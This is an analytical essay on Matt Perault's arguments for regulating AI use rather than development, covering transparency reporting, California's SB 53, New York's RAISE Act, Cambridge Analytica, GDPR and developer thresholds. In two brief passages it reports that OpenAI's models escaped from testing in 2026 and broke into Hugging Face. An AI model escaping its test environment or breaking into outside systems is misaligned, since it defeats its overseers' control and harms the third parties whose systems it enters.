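Perault's plan would let companies publish more than the minimum, and he expected that some might compete to do so. He cited the transparency reports of search and social media companies as a precedent. He also mentioned a policy that rivals might imitate or try to improve on, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safety and security practices of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

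Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had drawn a different lesson from the same reports in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that AI companies should count harmful outputs the way platforms count harmful posts, and that the law should require it if they refuse. The counts would cover what happens after release, which laboratory tests cannot show. They distinguished three kinds of harm: harm that users inflict on others, such as fake nude images; harm to users who trust wrong medical or legal advice; and bad output that nobody asked for, such as defamation.

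For each category, a company would define the harm, explain how it detects the harm, report how often it occurred, and assess how well its safeguards worked. If the output broke the terms of service, the company would also describe its enforcement. Companies that host open models would report on those models, since the original developers can't see what people do with copies on their own computers.

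A company can estimate how often a problem occurs by reviewing a random sample of conversations. Suppose that people have 200 million conversations with Heron 2 in three months, and its developer picks 20,000 at random. Reviewers find a false and damaging claim about a real person in 10 of them, or 0.05 percent, which suggests about 100,000 such conversations overall. Because the estimate is based on only 10 cases, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 50,000 to 180,000. The developer's software had flagged 2 of the 10, so it probably misses most cases. The AI Model Facts sheet would include none of these figures. A company that published only its flagged cases would leave out the ones its software missed, as Facebook's 97 percent detection rates did.

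The two scientists admitted that their approach has real costs. Software can pick out conversations about law or medicine, but an expert has to judge whether the advice was wrong. A small developer would find that expert review harder to pay for than the six facts. The duty to define each harm is also the part most open to legal challenge under the ruling in *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

The history of platform transparency reports partly supports Perault. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, traces them to Google's first report in 2010. Six companies published one in 2012, more than 60 in 2015 and 88 by 2021, though they had no general legal duty to do so. Companies competed to some extent. For example, Apple and WordPress publicized their good scores from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which rated companies on privacy and free speech. But outsiders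 had set the criteria, and the biggest growth in reporting followed Snowden's leak. New voluntary reporting by major platforms has declined steeply since 2021, and X stopped updating its transparency site.

Bommasani and colleagues also criticized the reports because platforms decide what to include and can leave out whatever makes them look bad. Platforms measure things differently, which prevents comparison, and often don't explain their methods. Outsiders rarely get enough access to check the numbers. A mandate produced better information in Europe, where 19 platforms filed the first reports under the Digital Services Act. X had to disclose that it had more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English but at most two each for Polish, Italian and Dutch.

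They proposed that AI developers all answer the same 100 questions, from the data and labor behind a model to how often users break its rules. A developer could decline to answer a question but would still list it and ideally explain why. They acknowledged that platforms' reports had been expensive, and that critics wondered whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Perault's objection about startups could also be raised against a list of 100 questions.

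### Whether AI companies compete to disclose more

The same research group scores AI developers in its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is the best available test of Perault's expectation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average rose from 37 points in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but fell to about 40 in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta dropped from 60 to 31. OpenAI lost 14 points and Mistral lost 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

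Part of the fall occurred because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies. But some disclosures did disappear. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. The researchers did not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these topics.

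Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. The researchers infer that large companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one, which suggests they are unlikely to compete to disclose more. Anthropic, Perault's own example, did not submit a report to the index, so the researchers gathered its information themselves. It still disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did, along with some things that OpenAI did not.

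The scores also complicate his point about startups. AI21 Labs and Writer, both far smaller than Google or Meta, ranked in the top three with IBM. All three sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for more information than consumers do. Small companies can evidently disclose a lot when they want to, but a voluntary report doesn't carry the legal penalties that worried Perault.

### California's and New York's laws

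Legislatures have gone beyond AI Model Facts. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the law has applied since January 2026. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) says industry lobbying weakened it before it was enacted. As enacted, the law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers of the most powerful models must publish a report with each new model. The report must include the model's release date and supported languages, which are both on Perault's list. These developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

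New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out its duties. The largest developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All developers of frontier models, the law's term for models that need the most computing power, must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In November, the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

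These laws do not meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand either. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and its incident rules cover events such as a loss of control that injures someone. Heron 2's 100,000 false accusations would not count. New York has also exempted the incident reports from its public records law, so outside researchers will not learn everything that officials do.

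California and New York both face pressure to go further. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. OpenAI's models had escaped from testing and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). This fits Perault's theory that large companies can live with rules that burden their rivals, but the incident is enough to explain the request. In New York, a proposed second RAISE Act would add independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

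SB 53 does not seem to have drawn a lawsuit so far. Perault's constitutional argument would apply most directly to the safety frameworks, because a company has to explain how it judges risks that may never materialize. The current test concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued, and a federal judge refused to suspend the law for the company while the case continues. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's defense, which is that transparency for the public is an important government interest. The appeal is before the Ninth Circuit, the court that decided both Bonta cases. It heard argument on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

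## 2025 to 2026: regulating the use of AI or its development

Perault's objection to broad disclosure duties is part of a larger position he has argued since joining a16z. He thinks the law should punish people who use AI to do harm and impose no special duties on building models. He bases this on how governments treated the internet, and he has cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which happened while he was at Facebook, as an example. Regulators' findings in that case support only part of his position.

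### The argument from internet history

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that lawmakers put no burdens on the protocols that carry internet traffic, web pages and email (TCP/IP, HTTP and SMTP). Developers could build on them freely, and the law punished anyone who used the result to commit a crime. He compares this to how the law treats hammers. Someone who attacks a person with a hammer goes to prison, but no special law governs how companies make them.

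He argues that existing law already covers most harmful uses of AI, because fraud, civil rights, antitrust and consumer protection laws contain no exception for it, but that enforcing these laws is harder. In Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Nathan Labenz, he recalled a law school summer at the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, where lawyers built cases from unclear facts. He expects discrimination involving AI to be just as hard to identify, so he thinks enforcers will need more staff, money and technical training. If existing law leaves a gap, he would accept new laws aimed at "marginal risk," the danger that AI adds to what people could already do without it.

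The comparison with protocols is loose. TCP/IP moves data regardless of its content, and no single company runs it. A chatbot's developer trains the model, usually runs it on servers it controls, and can change how the model responds.

Rob Atkinson, president of the technology think tank ITIF, made a better comparison in its June 2025 podcast *The Case for Smarter AI Regulation, With Matt Perault*. Intending to support Perault, he said that car safety regulators don't tell manufacturers how to weld a joint, only how strong it must be. But a strength requirement applies before anyone crashes. Lawmakers could likewise require that a model refuse to help someone make a pathogen, without waiting for a harmful use, and let engineers decide how to achieve this.

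### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan collected data through a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people downloaded it, but Facebook also let apps collect data about their users' friends. According to MediaPost's *FTC Sues Cambridge Analytica Over Facebook Data Grab*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Kogan obtained data on 50 to 65 million people, roughly 200 for each download. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

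Perault told Labenz that the data transfer to Kogan was legitimate under Facebook's terms, and probably desirable, since academics usually want more data from platforms. He objected to what Kogan did with the data afterward. He argued that AI policy should likewise let researchers experiment and penalize misuse.

Regulators objected to much more than Kogan's conduct. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), filed on the FTC's behalf, makes these allegations about Facebook:

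- It shared friends' data by default and never asked the friends. The setting that stopped this was on a different page from the main privacy settings.
- It kept sharing the data after a 2012 FTC order barred it from misleading users about who could see their information.
- It generally gave developers access once they had ticked a box accepting its rules. Software checked that an app linked to a privacy policy, but Facebook didn't review what the policy said.
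- It punished rule-breaking more or less severely depending partly on how much money the developer brought in.
- When it investigated in 2018, it could not establish where most of the data had gone.

Facebook settled with the FTC for $5 billion, so no court ruled on these claims. It also paid $100 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which said the company had for two years told investors that data misuse was hypothetical when it knew misuse had happened, according to the Daily Herald. A Canadian appeals court later found that Facebook broke privacy law by sharing data with app developers, according to MLex's *Facebook appeal of Canadian privacy commissioner win draws comments from intervenors* (2026). Canada's Supreme Court heard the company's appeal in March 2026 and reserved its decision. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that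 it had misled consumers about privacy, according to Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026). About two months earlier, Meta had agreed to pay 48 other states $18 billion over claims that included Cambridge Analytica, according to Digital Journal's *Judge orders Meta to pay $25 bn to New Mexico* (2026).

Perault is right about Facebook's terms, but they were part of the problem, because nearly all the people whose data Kogan took had never agreed to his quiz. Facebook's controls also resembled the system Perault recommends for AI, in that the company gave access freely and relied on punishing misuse later. This failed because Facebook enforced its rules unevenly and kept too few records. A public prosecutor would not have Facebook's commercial motive for leniency, but would have the same trouble tracing data without records.

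The case does support his view of existing law, since the FTC and New Mexico both relied on rules against deceiving consumers rather than a special statute for app platforms. But they penalized the company that designed the system, and New Mexico's penalty came twelve years after Kogan gathered the data.

### The lesson from European privacy law

Perault's other main example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. He told ITIF he had heard a competition scholar say that many studies found the law reduced venture investment and the number of new startups in Europe, and that none found the opposite. He did not name the scholar or the studies, but published research largely supports the claim.

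Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer of these vendors for EU users. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effects faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the arrival of new ones.

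These numbers are much better evidence than Perault's essays offer. However, they measure losses and leave out the value of the privacy people gained. If the law had driven out an app like Kogan's, a study of this kind would count its exit as a loss.

The GDPR is also an awkward example for the distinction between use and development. It mainly governs how companies use personal data, yet small companies bore much of the cost. A law's burden seems to depend at least as much on how much paperwork it demands and how many companies it covers as on whether it targets use or development.

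### Which developers count as large

Legislators often tell Perault that their bills apply only to the biggest developers. He replies that the usual ways of identifying those developers will also cover startups. He discussed the problem with Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at a16z, in the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, recorded after California enacted SB 53.

Some laws set thresholds for the number of operations used to train a model. Appenzeller called any fixed number a "time bomb" because AI chips had become about a thousand times faster in ten years. The threshold in the EU's AI Act, for example, is 10²⁵ operations. Appenzeller put the speed of a widely used Nvidia chip at four quadrillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip would take about 79 years to reach the threshold. A chip a thousand times faster would take 29 days, so rules meant for Google might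 then apply to a hobbyist.

That is a good reason to review the number regularly, but it doesn't show that the hobbyist's model would be safe. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations can help someone build a weapon, it will still be able to do so when training costs less.

Other bills set their thresholds in dollars. New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in mid-2025, would have covered developers that spent $100 million on training. Perault told Labenz he saw nothing in the bill to prevent the state from adding up spending on several models over several years. Under that reading, a startup that trained two $25 million models a year would become a "large developer" after two years. Appenzeller added that a startup building on someone else's open model may have no way to find out how much the original training cost.

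A law could solve both problems fairly simply by counting only what a developer itself spends within one year. That would not fully satisfy Perault, because Appenzeller said some startups had spent $100 million on training in their first 12 months. Those startups might still have only a handful of engineers and no lawyer.

Perault prefers a threshold based on revenue, such as the $500 million in SB 53, since a company with large sales can pay for compliance. He and Appenzeller acknowledged that this is also imperfect. One company reached annualized sales of $500 million after about 15 months with only tens of employees, which would put it in the same category as Google. A more serious weakness is that revenue doesn't measure danger, so a developer with a very capable model and nothing yet on sale would be exempt.

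### State laws and missing evidence

Perault would also have Congress govern the national AI market, including any rules on how companies build models, and have states punish harmful conduct within their borders. In 2025 a16z supported a proposal in Congress to bar most state AI regulation for ten years. Perault stressed that the proposal would still have let states enforce general laws, such as those on deceptive business practices. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

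The dispute then moved to the executive branch and the courts. An executive order directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them. In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, arguing in part that the law interferes with interstate commerce.

*The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), an essay published the following week, examines that ground. Jai Ramaswamy is a16z's chief legal and policy officer. Courts read the Constitution as limiting state laws that burden commerce elsewhere, and under a 1970 Supreme Court case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a judge must ask whether the burden is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. The essay argues that judges almost never have the data to answer and don't know how large an excess is too large. A law that costs $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive,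 but nobody can say whether one that costs $3 or $4 would.

Ramaswamy and Perault propose that legislators attach to each AI bill a statement of its estimated costs and benefits and the alternatives they rejected. A government office would check the estimates every six to twelve months after enactment. Companies could report their compliance costs anonymously, state attorneys general would audit the benefits, and judges would be trained to weigh costs against benefits.

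This is the most even-handed of Perault's a16z writings, because it accepts that better evidence would save some state laws and defeat others. It also develops the "regulatory curiosity" he proposed in 2021. But it seems inconsistent with his objection to making developers forecast risks, since here he wants legislators to forecast the effects of their bills. The cost figures would also come from companies that choose to report them and have an interest in high numbers.

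By March 2026, lawmakers in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, already more than in all of 2025. As of December 2026, developers still face state rules, such as SB 53, of the kind Perault wanted Congress to prevent.

### Harms that no penalty can undo

Labenz put the main objection to Perault: some harms are so large that punishment afterward is pointless. If a laboratory leak caused the COVID-19 pandemic, he said, fining the laboratory would hardly make up for more than 10 million deaths. An AI developer might likewise lose control of a dangerous system before releasing it, and then there would be no harmful user to prosecute.

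Perault answered that society did not respond to the pandemic by restricting biological research, presumably because the same research helps prevent the next pandemic. He also doubted that safety plans work. A company can publish a plan full of protocols and still have accidents, so requiring one might slow development without preventing much harm.

The first answer is weak. Perault said he didn't know the legal rules for biology, and those rules do not fit his argument. US laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections, even if they have harmed no one. In May 2025 President Trump also ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous experiments that make pathogens more harmful.

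Perault's second answer is stronger, and Labenz largely accepted it. Labenz defended safety plans mainly as a way for the public to avoid "flying blind" about what companies have built. Perault replied with AI Model Facts, but that sheet would cover only released models, not the ones a company keeps to itself.

Events since then favor Labenz. Appenzeller dismissed the idea of AI acting dangerously on its own, saying that models could work alone for a few hours at most, and only on simple tasks. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from testing and broke into Hugging Face. The damage was not on the scale of a pandemic, and existing computer crime and negligence law may well apply. But the break-in happened during development, the stage that Perault wants to leave free of special duties.

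### What others have learned from platforms

Several people with experience of the same platforms have reached quite different conclusions from Perault's. David Evan Harris worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023. Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, told a Senate subcommittee that competition defeats voluntary restraint. In 2018 Facebook reduced the number of viral videos it showed people, and TikTok filled the gap. Meta later promoted the same kind of video to win users back. The episode gives a reason to doubt Perault's hope that AI companies will compete to disclose more than the law requires, though it isn't proof, because TikTok might have grown anyway. Like Perault, Harris wants AI companies to be liable for the harm their products do.

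Sean Evins, a former head of public policy at Meta who is now a partner at the communications firm Kekst CNC, disagrees with Perault about timing. Evins (2025) writes in *I had a front-row seat to the social media revolution* that social media platforms were "too big, too embedded, too essential" by the time governments tried to regulate them. He wants testing and audits before AI becomes part of systems such as power grids. His examples of what could go wrong there are hypothetical, but the concern is reasonable. Perault's preferred revenue threshold would impose duties only after a company had become successful.

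Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, want AI companies to set up similar bodies. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, they argue that such a body needs independent members with secure funding, standards that the company cannot rewrite for convenience, and published decisions. They report that their board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's count, Meta adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations at least in part.

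The board publishes its reasoning, which is an advantage over an internal safety team. But its binding decisions are about whether particular posts stay up, and Meta removes millions of posts every quarter. An AI company's most important choices are about how to train a model and whether to release it. Yoshino and Lemos want the new bodies to make binding decisions too, but a company would have to agree to give up that power.

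Ruth Appel, a communication researcher at Stanford, compares chatbots and social media more systematically in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024). She found that they share many features, such as moderating content, adapting to each user and not showing how they reach decisions. But people can often see when a platform removes a post, while they may not notice when a developer has trained a model to avoid certain answers. That makes outside scrutiny more important for AI. Appel recommends audits, larger trust and safety teams, and legal protection for independent researchers. Perault had proposed similar protection before he joined a16z.

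### Who benefits from light rules

Perault's employer, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies and stands to gain if they face fewer duties. Johnston (2026) develops this objection in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, written for The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies. The article examines 18 of the firm's investments. One is Doublespeed, which received $1 million from the firm in 2025 and uses thousands of phones to run fake social media accounts that pass off AI-generated advertising as posts by real people. Johnston also notes that the firm helped launch a $100 million political fund and pushed for the executive order against state AI laws.

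Perault says a16z wants AI products that people trust because its funds last ten years, and its investments would fail if AI boomed and then caused so much harm that people turned against it. He told Labenz that many people wrongly assume he would count it a success if no AI laws passed.

A long horizon gives investors a reason to fear a general collapse of trust, but less reason to worry about harm to outsiders that never threatens the whole market, such as deceptive advertising aimed at older people. A fund can also profit from one company while everyone else shares the damage to the industry's reputation. Labenz raised the further difficulty that many people in the field expect AI to match humans at most tasks in less than ten years.

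None of this makes Perault's arguments wrong, and he was already making the one about compliance costs when he was at UNC. But the investments do test whether he is sincere about punishing harmful use. By his own principle, if a company deceives consumers, prosecutors should pursue it just as readily when a16z has invested in it.
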